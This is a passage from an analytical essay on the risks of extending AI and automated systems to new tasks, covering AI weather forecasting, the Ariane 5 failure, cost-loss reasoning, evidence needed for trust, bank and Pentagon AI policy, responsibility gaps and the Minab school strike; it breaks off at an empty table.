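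*Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models* (Davis, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on the US West Coast. It compared Aurora and four other AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, on 152 daily forecasts from November 2023 to March 2024. The team's earlier slides, *Do AI models produce better atmospheric river forecasts than physics-based models* (2025), describe the method. Software marks the atmospheric rivers in each forecast and in ERA5, and a forecast counts as a hit if the centre of its river is within 1,000 kilometres of the centre of one in ERA5.

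Aurora and GraphCast had the smallest errors in predicting the total moisture in the air. But HRES was the best at detecting atmospheric rivers for the first four days, and Davis and colleagues found that Aurora was consistently the worst of the six models. The results were similar when the researchers reduced the limit to 500 kilometres.

Blurring is a possible explanation. Suppose that ten points along a coast normally have 10 units of moisture, that a river raises one point to 40, and that the software counts anything above 30 as a river. One forecast puts the 40 units at the neighbouring point instead. It is wrong by 30 units at two points, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is 13.4. A blurred forecast has 20 units at the correct point and at the points on either side. Its typical error is only 7.7, but the software finds no river in it because no point is above 30.

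The slides also suggest that the cause may be the AI models' coarser grids or too few West Coast rivers in the training data. The detection method may contribute too. Messori and colleagues point out that many of these methods were originally designed for physical models and reanalysis data, so they may favour physical forecasts.

Other studies of atmospheric rivers used other measures and reached more favourable conclusions. Huang (2026) found that Aurora's errors up to a week ahead were comparable to those of operational forecasts, although the intensity of its extremes fell sharply at two to three weeks. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and AIFS predicted the location of rain better than two of NOAA's physical forecasts for up to ten days, but this advantage didn't carry over directly to the amount of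 rain. These results can all be correct, since detecting a river, locating its rain and predicting how much will fall are different tasks. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of shared tests for forecasts of dangerous weather, therefore uses different measures for different hazards.

### Ariane 5 and a hidden assumption

A system can also fail because its design depends on something that was true in the old task and isn't in the new one. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about half a minute after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The official inquiry, Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reconstructed what happened:

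1. An alignment program, which gave useful results only before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.
2. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767.
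3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number became too large, and the conversion failed.
4. The guidance unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
5. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

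The engineers hadn't simply overlooked the risk. They identified seven variables that could cause this kind of failure and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the horizontal speed, that was true on Ariane 4. Suppose the number had never exceeded 10,000 there. The limit would have been more than three times the highest value, but a value five times as high would have been 50,000. (The inquiry doesn't give the actual numbers.)

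The backup depended on a second assumption, that failures would come from random hardware faults, which the designers expected would rarely affect both units at once. An identical backup protects well against such faults but is useless against a design error that both units share. Several AI weather models used as backups for one another have a similar weakness, because they tend to miss the same record-breaking events.

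The tests didn't reveal the problem because none of them combined the real guidance unit with the new flight path. Engineers tested the unit thoroughly, but without the trajectory of Ariane 5. They also simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software in place of the unit, partly because the unit had already passed its own tests. After the accident, simulations that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. Lions and colleagues recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives.

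That would be much harder for a neural network, which has no short list of variables to check. Its failures may also be less obvious. Ariane's guidance units stopped working, whereas the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones kept producing plausible forecasts in which the storms were far too weak.

The Ariane 5 accident is better evidence of how an extension can fail than of how often extensions fail, because successful reuse rarely leads to an inquiry. It doesn't show that reusing software is usually a mistake, and rewriting software that works can introduce new errors. It does show why a long record of success may not establish that a system is safe to extend, since no number of Ariane 4 flights would have produced the speeds of Ariane 5.

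### When errors cost more

Even if a system makes exactly the same errors in the new task, it can become unsuitable because the errors cost more. The standard way to analyse this is the *cost-loss rule*, which Price and colleagues trace to a paper from 1952. Suppose that protecting against a storm costs C and prevents a loss of L. Someone who protects always pays C. Someone who doesn't will lose L with probability p, or pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

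p > C/L

If protection costs 10 and the loss would be 100, the threshold is 10%. If the loss would be 1,000, the threshold is 1%. When the forecast probability is 5%, only the user with the larger loss should pay for protection.

The same change can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. The table compares two yes-or-no storm forecasts over 1,000 days with 50 storms. Users protect themselves whenever there is a warning.

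| | Forecast with more warnings | Forecast with fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Storms caught | 40 | 36 |
| False alarms | 60 | 14 |
| Total cost if each loss is 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Total cost if each loss is 1,000 | 11,000 | 14,500 |

With a loss of 100, the forecast with fewer warnings is slightly better, and both are far better than never protecting, which would cost 5,000. With a loss of 1,000, the forecast with more warnings is better, but users would do better still to ignore both forecasts and protect every day, which would cost only 10,000.

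Meteorologists summarise such comparisons as *relative economic value*:

REV = (E_c − E_f) / (E_c − E_p)

Here E_f is the cost of following the forecast, E_p is the cost with a perfect forecast, and E_c is the cost without a forecast, when the user either always or never protects, whichever is cheaper. A perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, the forecast with more warnings has a value of 0.67 when the loss is 100, but the same forecast has a value of −0.11 when the loss is 1,000.

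### AIFS and the physical model in European cities

In *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AIFS and HRES. According to the *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026), they checked about a year of five-day temperature and wind forecasts, starting in March 2024, against ERA5.

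In some Southern European cities, HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap compared with the loss, because it missed fewer extremes, while AIFS was more valuable when protection was relatively expensive. A city that chose AIFS because protection was expensive would therefore have to reconsider if it later used the forecasts to prevent much larger losses.

The researchers also allowed for losses that compound when a forecast misses several events in a row, and for the possibility that people stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed the conclusions substantially. In the storm example, suppose users ignore one in ten warnings from the forecast with more false alarms. They would then protect against only 36 of the 50 storms, the same number as with the other forecast, but would act on 54 false alarms instead of 14, so the forecast with more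 false alarms would no longer be the better choice for anyone.

One year contains few extremes for any single city, so these results are weak evidence about which model a particular city should use. ERA5 may also favour AIFS, which was trained on it. The results are stronger evidence that ranking models by accuracy can't replace a calculation based on the user's own costs.

### Very low and very high thresholds

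A probability forecast lets users choose their own threshold, which solves part of the problem. But the probabilities have to be right near that threshold, and a general test of calibration may not show whether they are.

Suppose a forecast gives a 0.5% probability of a storm on days when the real chance is 2%. This error adds only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score on those days, which is too little to notice. It doesn't affect the user with a loss of 100, who shouldn't protect at either probability. But the user with a loss of 1,000 will leave the site unprotected, losing 20 on average to save the 10 that protection costs. This user needs the forecast to be accurate at low probabilities, which the other user never needed to test.

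An ensemble of 51 members can't even express a probability of 1% directly, because one member is about 2% of the total.

Tests on real forecasts also show that useful predictions are hard to make at low thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that an AI ensemble's one-day forecasts of unusually warm weather had value for cost-loss ratios from 1% to 71%, but its forecasts of unusually strong wind had value only from 4% to 25%. The wind forecasts could therefore help a user with a threshold of 10% but not one with a threshold of 1%. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) compared another AI model with one from Google DeepMind and with ECMWF's physical ensemble. The models' forecasts of rain and wind speed had little or no value below a ratio of 1%.

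Some decisions need a very high threshold instead, because acting on a wrong prediction does great harm. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if the prediction is right and does harm H if it is wrong. On average, acting is better only if pB > (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (H + B)

If a model that identifies missile launchers in satellite images only prompts an analyst to take another look, a false alarm wastes a minute of the analyst's time, and the confidence threshold can be low. If commanders instead use it to order strikes, and they judge hitting the wrong vehicle to be 99 times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 99%. If the model reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, commanders will hit the wrong vehicle five times as often as they expect. Even a small calibration error can therefore matter a great deal after a change of use, though this calculation doesn't determine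 whether a strike is lawful or morally acceptable.

### One model and three requests

A government official might ask a general-purpose model with web search where a hurricane will be in three days, how inflation will develop over the next year, and how to divide ten air-defence batteries between a northern and a southern port. The model might answer each question within a minute, in the same clear prose and with the same stated confidence of 70%.

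| | Storm track | Inflation path | Air-defence batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely basis of the answer | Published forecasts from specialised models | Recent figures, economists' forecasts and training data | Accounts of past wars and what the official supplied |
| When the official can check it | In three days | Month by month for a year | Possibly never |
| Who might react to it | Nobody who can move the storm | Firms, households and the central bank | The enemy |

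The 70% has a clear meaning for the storm if the official defines how close the forecast has to be. The official could check the model's calibration over many storms, but checking it for inflation would take many years. For the batteries, it is unclear what would count as a correct forecast. If no attack comes, the batteries may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have planned to attack.

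Suppose that seven of the last ten attacks hit the northern port, so the model recommends placing seven batteries there and three in the south. Even if this split accurately reflects past attacks, an enemy who can see the batteries may respond by attacking the south. The model would have treated the problem like a weather forecast, as if the next attack didn't depend on the defence.

Three days later, the hurricane is where the model said it would be. How much more should the official now trust the advice about the batteries? Suppose the official originally gave it a 50% chance of being sound. A model that can allocate forces well would get the storm right 95% of the time, say, and one that can't would still get it right 90% of the time, because either could look up a good forecast. The chance that the advice is sound then rises to

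0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

A wrong storm track would have been more informative. It would have lowered the chance to 33%, because a model that fails at such an easy task may have broader problems.

A supporter of general capability could reply that these numbers hold only if the model just looked up the answer. If the task had been to work out the track from raw observations, a model without much general ability might have succeeded only 60% of the time. The same success would then raise the official's confidence from 50% to about 61%. That would be evidence of transfer, but far too weak to decide where to put the batteries.

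The official could find out which case applies by turning off the web search and asking both questions again. If the storm forecast becomes useless but the military advice about the batteries stays the same, the forecast was good because of a source that wasn't used for the advice.

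## How much evidence an extension needs

The official who asked about the air-defence batteries might point out that the model has never yet given bad advice, which is reassuring only if it has given a lot of advice that somebody could check.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

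(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one trial a quarter | Time needed at one trial a day |
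|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 10 years | 40 days |
| 300 | 1% | 75 years | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 years | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7,500 years | 82 years |

Ten years of quarterly economic forecasts without a serious failure therefore can't rule out an average of one every three and a half years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so it would then take about 47,000 trials to bring the bound below 1 in 10,000.

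The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how often people use the system. War on the Rocks reports that the goal for Maven is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean a failure every ten hours on average.

Comparing two models' average errors takes far fewer trials than estimating how often they fail disastrously, because every forecast provides some information about average error. A weather centre can learn in a season or two that a new model is usually more accurate but still know very little about its worst failures.

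The 3/n bound can also be too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions, and that it is better to use all the available information. Suppose a central bank's current method fails badly in 3% of quarters, and a new one has had no failures in 40. The bound of 7.2% seems to favour the current method. But if the bank initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate for the new method would now be 2.4%, with a 71% chance that the new method is better.

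This calculation can include the system's record on its old task. If the system had 400 clean trials on that task, and each counts as a tenth of a trial on the new one, they add 40 trials and roughly halve the bound. If they count for nothing, the bound does not change. A supporter of the extension has to justify the figure of a tenth, which is a more precise claim than saying that the model is good.

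### Correlated trials and missing outcomes

Weather offers many trials, but forecasts for the same storm may not be independent. The US National Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, for only 13 storms. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, its track errors were low for Erin and Melissa and much larger for Imelda and Fernand. If 240 independent forecasts had no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. If all the forecasts for a storm succeed or fail together, there are only 13 independent trials and the bound is 21%.

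One season may also be unusually easy or hard to forecast. The hurricane center measures this with simple statistical baselines that don't use the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the baseline's errors for Atlantic intensity were up to 90% larger than their five-year average, while those for eastern Pacific tracks were 5–15% smaller at most lead times. This is a good reason to wait for several seasons before drawing strong conclusions, though each year's storms add evidence.

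War offers almost no comparable trials. The 13,000 targets in Iran came from one campaign against one enemy, so they are closer to one trial than to 13,000 for questions such as whether the system will work against a different enemy.

The calculation also assumes that investigators discover every mistake. If they discover only a fraction d, the bound becomes about 3/(nd). After a thousand strikes with no known mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% if investigators discovered every mistake, but 3% if they discovered only one in ten.

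### How a hurricane model gets into the blend

Weather centres have a well-developed way of extending trust gradually. The National Hurricane Center took Google DeepMind's cyclone model through four steps:

1. **Past storms.** Before the 2025 season, Google let outside specialists run the model on earlier storms. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, writes that it did well enough for the hurricane center to consider it in real time. (He had a small role in designing how Google presented the model to the public.)
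2. **Parallel live running.** The model made forecasts during the season beside the existing ones. This also tests whether forecasts arrive on time, and several AI models' forecasts didn't always.
3. **Guidance.** As forecasters gained experience, they began to use the model alongside their other tools. Norcross says that for most of the season they didn't know how much weight to give it.
4. **The blend.** Forecasters also consult *consensus* forecasts, which average several models. By June 2026 the hurricane center had added DeepMind's model to its blends for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds.

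In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center doesn't like to judge a new tool by a single storm. Even so, the model went from its first live season to use in the blends in about a year.

The last step gives the model limited influence. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists six members in the track blend, which is a simple average. If DeepMind's model puts a storm 120 miles too far west and the other five are right, the blend is off by 20 miles. A human forecaster then decides how to use the blend.

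The center also chooses models separately for each quantity. ECMWF's physical model is in the track blend but not the intensity blend, which makes sense because it had little or no skill on intensity in 2025. The six other AI models on the list, including ECMWF's and NOAA's, aren't in any of the blends. DeepMind's model is also left out of HCCA, a more complex blend that weights and corrects its members using their past errors. The center doesn't explain why, but one season is a short record for learning a model's typical errors.

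ECMWF's experience shows how a centre can withdraw a model. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that ECMWF had run models from other developers since 2023. By early 2026 it was running four: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet. It ran them twice a day in experimental mode and published some of the results as charts.

Before upgrading its physical model in May 2026, ECMWF tested the AI models for two months on starting data from the new version. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast and Aurora got worse. Developers had fine-tuned both on ECMWF's operational data, which improved their forecasts but made the models more sensitive to a change in that data. GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, but its average temperature error over the northern hemisphere hardly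 changed, so a centre that monitored only that average would have missed the regional change.

ECMWF then stopped running all four models. The test prompted the decision, but ECMWF also acted because the models were ageing, some didn't forecast rain, and other weather services now publish newer ones. Withdrawing them was easy because no official forecast depended on them.

### What bank supervisors ask for

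Banks use models to estimate losses, set prices and detect fraud, and they often want to reuse a working model for another task. US supervisors issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The three federal banking agencies write in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and that a bank doing so should consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls.

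A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, by checking its design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and should then keep monitoring it. If the bank urgently needs the model before it has been validated, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely, and explaining its limitations to the people involved. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get something changed. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

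These principles are sensible, but they have two large gaps. First, they aren't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act if managing models poorly leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Second, the agencies don't say how much evidence is enough.

The guidance's other gap is that it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers a conventional neural network that predicts loan defaults, but not a chatbot that a bank asks for the same prediction. General-purpose models are the easiest to extend to new tasks, since a user only has to type a different question. According to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026), the 2011 guidance implicitly covered them.

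The agencies left them out because the technology is new and changing fast, and they expect banks to set their own controls in the meantime. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

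### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Pentagon's strategy starts from the opposite concern, that its forces will get AI too late. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

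Hegseth's instruction on testing is awkwardly worded. He wants to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing and "test and evaluation and certification". He probably meant to eliminate the testing rules themselves, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", although without that ending the instruction could mean removing obstacles to testing.

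The memo doesn't abolish testing, since legal requirements remain and Hegseth asks for criteria for "robust experimentation" and for feedback from operators within days. Such feedback helps find common faults quickly, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses. The memo measures success by speed of deployment, amount of use and "mission impact". Only "mission impact", which the memo doesn't define, might include whether the system was right.

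Frequent updates make it harder to gather enough evidence, because each new version starts with no record of its own. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and a headquarters runs one exercise a week. Each version gets about 13 exercises before it is replaced, so even if it succeeds in all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 21%.

The Pentagon's capacity to test has also shrunk. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable AI systems and standard ways of testing them, but didn't make any office responsible or provide money. The article is a commentary arguing for more spending on evaluation, but it isn't hostile to the strategy and calls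 the removal of many older barriers long overdue.

The hurricane center and the Pentagon both want new models quickly. The hurricane center gives a model more influence as its scores come in, but the Pentagon's 30 days start when a company releases the model, regardless of what anyone has learned about it by then.

### Substitutes for real outcomes

Where outcomes are scarce, people have to find other evidence or limit the damage a failure can do.

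A *simulation* can produce 30,000 trials overnight. If the system never fails, that is evidence that its failure rate in the simulator is at most 1 in 10,000. But if 2% of real situations contain something the designers left out, such as a new kind of decoy, and the system fails in half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1%, however many simulated trials it passes. One of Hegseth's projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to link simulations more closely with operations. This could help a lot if staff use it to check whether the simulator would have predicted what happened in real operations.

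*Stress tests* check for failures in the hardest cases. A test on a few Category 5 storms would have exposed the weakness of the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones. For a language model that forecasts the economy, an invented crisis is a better test than the 2008 crisis, because the model may have learned from its training data what happened in 2008 (lookahead bias). Passing a stress test doesn't show how often a system will fail, because the testers only included the problems they thought of.

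Exercises can test the operators as well as the software. If a commander plants 60 wrong targets and the operators reject them all, they might still accept up to about 5% of such targets. The rate could be higher in war, when operators are tired and don't expect a test.

*Restricted authority* reduces the harm from each failure. The most useful restriction is often one-sided. For example, targeting software could be allowed to warn that a listed building may be a school before it is allowed to propose strikes, because a wrong warning only wastes some of an analyst's time. A company that buys homes to resell could limit its purchases until it has resold enough homes to know whether its prices were right. Zillow instead kept buying homes much faster than it resold them.

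As with the port's flood barrier, a system's good record under supervision may be partly due to the people who caught its mistakes. The hurricane center deals with this by scoring each model's forecasts separately from the official ones. A military staff could likewise record both the software's original proposal and what the officer approved.

Monitoring works best when people agree beforehand on a rule for withdrawing the system. Suppose they agree to stop using it after three failures in 50 decisions. If its failure rate is 1%, they will stop it wrongly in 1.4% of such batches. If the rate has risen to 5%, they will stop it in only 46% of them. That is good enough for a system that makes 50 checkable decisions a day, because the increase will probably be detected within days. For a quarterly forecast, one batch takes twelve and a half years. Following the rule also requires a fallback,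 so an organisation that has dismissed the staff who did the job before may not be able to follow it.

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, with evidence for each step. Writing one produces no new evidence, but it can expose assumptions. If the Ariane 4 engineers had written "safe because the horizontal speed stays below this value", someone moving the software to Ariane 5 could have checked whether that still held. But the people who write a safety case usually want approval, so it needs the kind of independent challenge that the bank supervisors describe.

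I think restricted authority is the most valuable of these, because it helps even when the tests have missed something.

### The argument from delay

People may die while a better system goes through testing and approval. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary death tolls from Hurricane Melissa of 45 in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The hurricane center gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice that a Category 5 storm would make landfall, and Norcross says that DeepMind's consistent forecasts encouraged the center to do so. If the center had required two full seasons of scores before using DeepMind's model, its forecasters would have had to work without it.

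Nobody can say how many deaths that would have caused. Reinhart's slides show that the official forecasts of Melissa's strength were better than every model's for up to four days ahead, so the forecasters contributed a great deal. But the argument is sound. Refusing to use a better forecast is also a decision, and its victims are harder to identify than those of a bad forecast.

A simple example shows when staged use helps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new forecast is better and would save 10 lives a year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would cause 30 deaths a year. After one year, the weather service can tell from its scores which is true, and keeps the forecast only if it is better. Suppose also that using it as guidance in the first year would bring 60% of the benefit and 10% of the harm.

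| Average lives saved | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Score it for a year without using it | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Use it as guidance, then fully | 4.2 | 8 | 12.2 |

Waiting is the worst choice here, so the argument from delay is a good reason not to wait. If the fault would kill 100 people a year, full use leads to a net loss of 4 lives, while waiting still saves 8 and guidance saves 10.8. Guidance does best in both cases because forecasters catch most of the harm. If they couldn't recognise the fault and failed to prevent 60% of the harm, guidance would save only 0.8 lives in the second case, and waiting would be much better.

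The example also assumes that a year of scores reveals the fault. People can score a weather forecast without acting on it, so they can gather evidence while they wait. Waiting produces less evidence about a system that provokes reactions. A company can't find out which owners will accept its algorithm's offers without making some, and a military staff can't find out how an enemy will respond to a plan it never carries out. If nobody can find out whether a system was right, neither waiting nor using it produces evidence.

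Staged use can itself make forecasts less accurate. When one model is right and the others in a blend are wrong, giving it one-sixth of the weight moves the blend only a sixth of the way towards the right answer. DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts in 2026 suggests that some of the official caution did reduce accuracy. But the caution also had a benefit. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, says that the official forecast seemed to home in on Hurricane Lowell's track faster than DeepMind's did, although DeepMind's had the smaller error overall.

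Hegseth applies the argument from delay to the whole department, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true for some uses, since soldiers can die when a headquarters takes too long to find a missile launcher. But the hurricane forecasters had evidence that DeepMind's model was good before they relied on it, whereas a model released last month has no record in military use showing that it is better than what it replaces.

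Delaying an upgrade also does less harm than it might seem to, because the older model stays in use. Two more months of testing mean two more months without the new version's improvements. That delay may be too long if staff will use the new model to summarise maintenance reports, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, but it is justified before letting the model propose targets.

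## Who is responsible when an extended system fails

Suppose the port lets software close its flood barrier without an operator's approval, and a mistaken closure wrecks a ship. People who ask who is responsible may mean several different things.

People who ask who is responsible for a wreck may want to know who *caused* it. The supplier, the port's managers and the ship's captain may all be causes, if the wreck wouldn't have happened without each one's actions. But someone is *blameworthy* only if they knew or should have known about the danger and could reasonably have acted differently. Legal *liability*, which means having to pay or accept a punishment, depends on the law. A company can be liable for a faulty product even if it took every care, and a careless official can be immune from lawsuits. Someone may also owe the public an *explanation*. The head of the port should have to explain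 the accident even if she started the job last week and did nothing wrong.

An accountability gap can therefore exist in one sense and not in another. An insurer might compensate the shipowner in full even though nobody learns why the barrier closed, or an inquiry might fully explain the closure without anyone compensating the shipowner.

### Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns fails, there may be nobody to blame. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and an operator who follows the manual can control it. If it fails, either the maker built it badly or the operator misused it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which nobody programmed. Matthias thought that neither the maker nor the operator would have enough control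 over it to deserve the blame, and that society was unlikely to give up such machines.

Current weather models and language models mostly don't learn while people use them, because their developers fix the parameters before release. But the developers still can't predict what a model will do with every new input, and for that reason much of the argument applies to these models too.

Critics reply that people are often to blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who drives a car with untested brakes doesn't know where it will crash, but does know the brakes are untested. In the same way, the port's managers are to blame if they let the software act alone without testing it in that role, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argued that people decide how to divide responsibility for a technology,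 so a gap would result from their choices and not from the technology.

This reply works well when an identifiable person carelessly chooses to deploy a system. If the port tested the software thoroughly and a rare failure still happened, perhaps nobody is to blame, as with a rare side effect of a well-tested medicine, but the port can still pay for the damage and explain the failure. The reply works worst when many people each made a small part of the decision.

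*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into four gaps. The examples in the table apply them to the port.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame or punish | Each manager made only a small, reasonable-looking decision |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to those affected | The operator can't tell the shipowner why the barrier closed |
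| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The supplier keeps the software secret, so the port can't answer the city council |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and can do it | Nobody at the port thinks it is their job to test the software |

They argue that opaque software is only one cause of these gaps and that laws and organisations can create them too. That seems right, because three of the four examples could arise even if the software were a simple spreadsheet.

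When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on the human operator nearest to the machine, who may have had little power to prevent the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them would overlook the people who designed the automation and the training.

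### What an extension adds

Extending a system to a new task tends to separate knowledge of the system from control over it. The developer tested the system on the original task and knows its weaknesses there, but may never hear that the buyer is using it for a new one. The operator then has to approve the system's recommendations on the new task, often without the time or information to check them.

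If the system fails, the developer, the buyer and the operator each have a defence. The developer never claimed that the system could do the new task. The buyer relied on a system with an excellent record and kept a person in charge. The operator used what the organisation supplied, as the organisation expected. The buyer's defence is usually the weakest, because the buyer chose the new task and could have paid for a test.

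But some extensions happen without anyone deciding to make them. Staff find a tool reliable for one task and gradually start to depend on it for another. No contract changes and no manager approves the new use, so nobody is assigned to test the tool for it.

Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose one reviewer, knowing nobody else will check, catches 80% of errors, while five reviewers who each assume the others are checking catch 20% each. Even if the five work independently, together they catch only 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. They would also share the blame for a missed error, which makes it harder to hold any of them accountable.

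### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the investigation. The article reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

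President Trump said Iran was responsible. But US investigators reached a preliminary finding that US forces carried out the strike because of a "targeting error", according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*.

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, reports that between 2013 and 2016 the school gained a fence separating it from the base, its own public entrances, and a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that record to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

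People inside the US government had noticed the changes. One analyst recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that military officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

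### What is known about the role of AI

Nobody has established that AI caused the error. The DIA's record was wrong before it reached Maven. Early in the inquiry, Just Security wrote that investigators were examining AI tools but that officials thought the tools were an unlikely source of the mistake.

By September, officials involved in the investigation were saying that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. The personnel had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials couldn't explain why they expected this. The officials were describing what people believed about the software, not a wrong output from it. Later stories, such as the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relay the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, though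 it has an interest in saying so.

Maven may also have contributed by speeding up the work. According to the officials, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, which left less time for someone to notice a mistake. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, which would have shortened the reviews whatever software the staff used.

If the officials are right about what staff expected, staff relied on a system that combines intelligence to also check whether the intelligence was current, though nobody had decided to extend it to that task. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides. Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the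 intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This shows that the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to build it sooner.

The two accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources describe staff who ignored warnings, while the officials describe staff who expected the software to warn them. Both could be true if different people or systems were involved, or if warnings about old data were so common that staff stopped reading them. The difference affects who is to blame, because staff who dismiss a warning take a known risk, while those who assume that no warning means no problem have misunderstood the software, which may be the fault of whoever trained them.

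### Who could have stopped it

| Who | What they could have done | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
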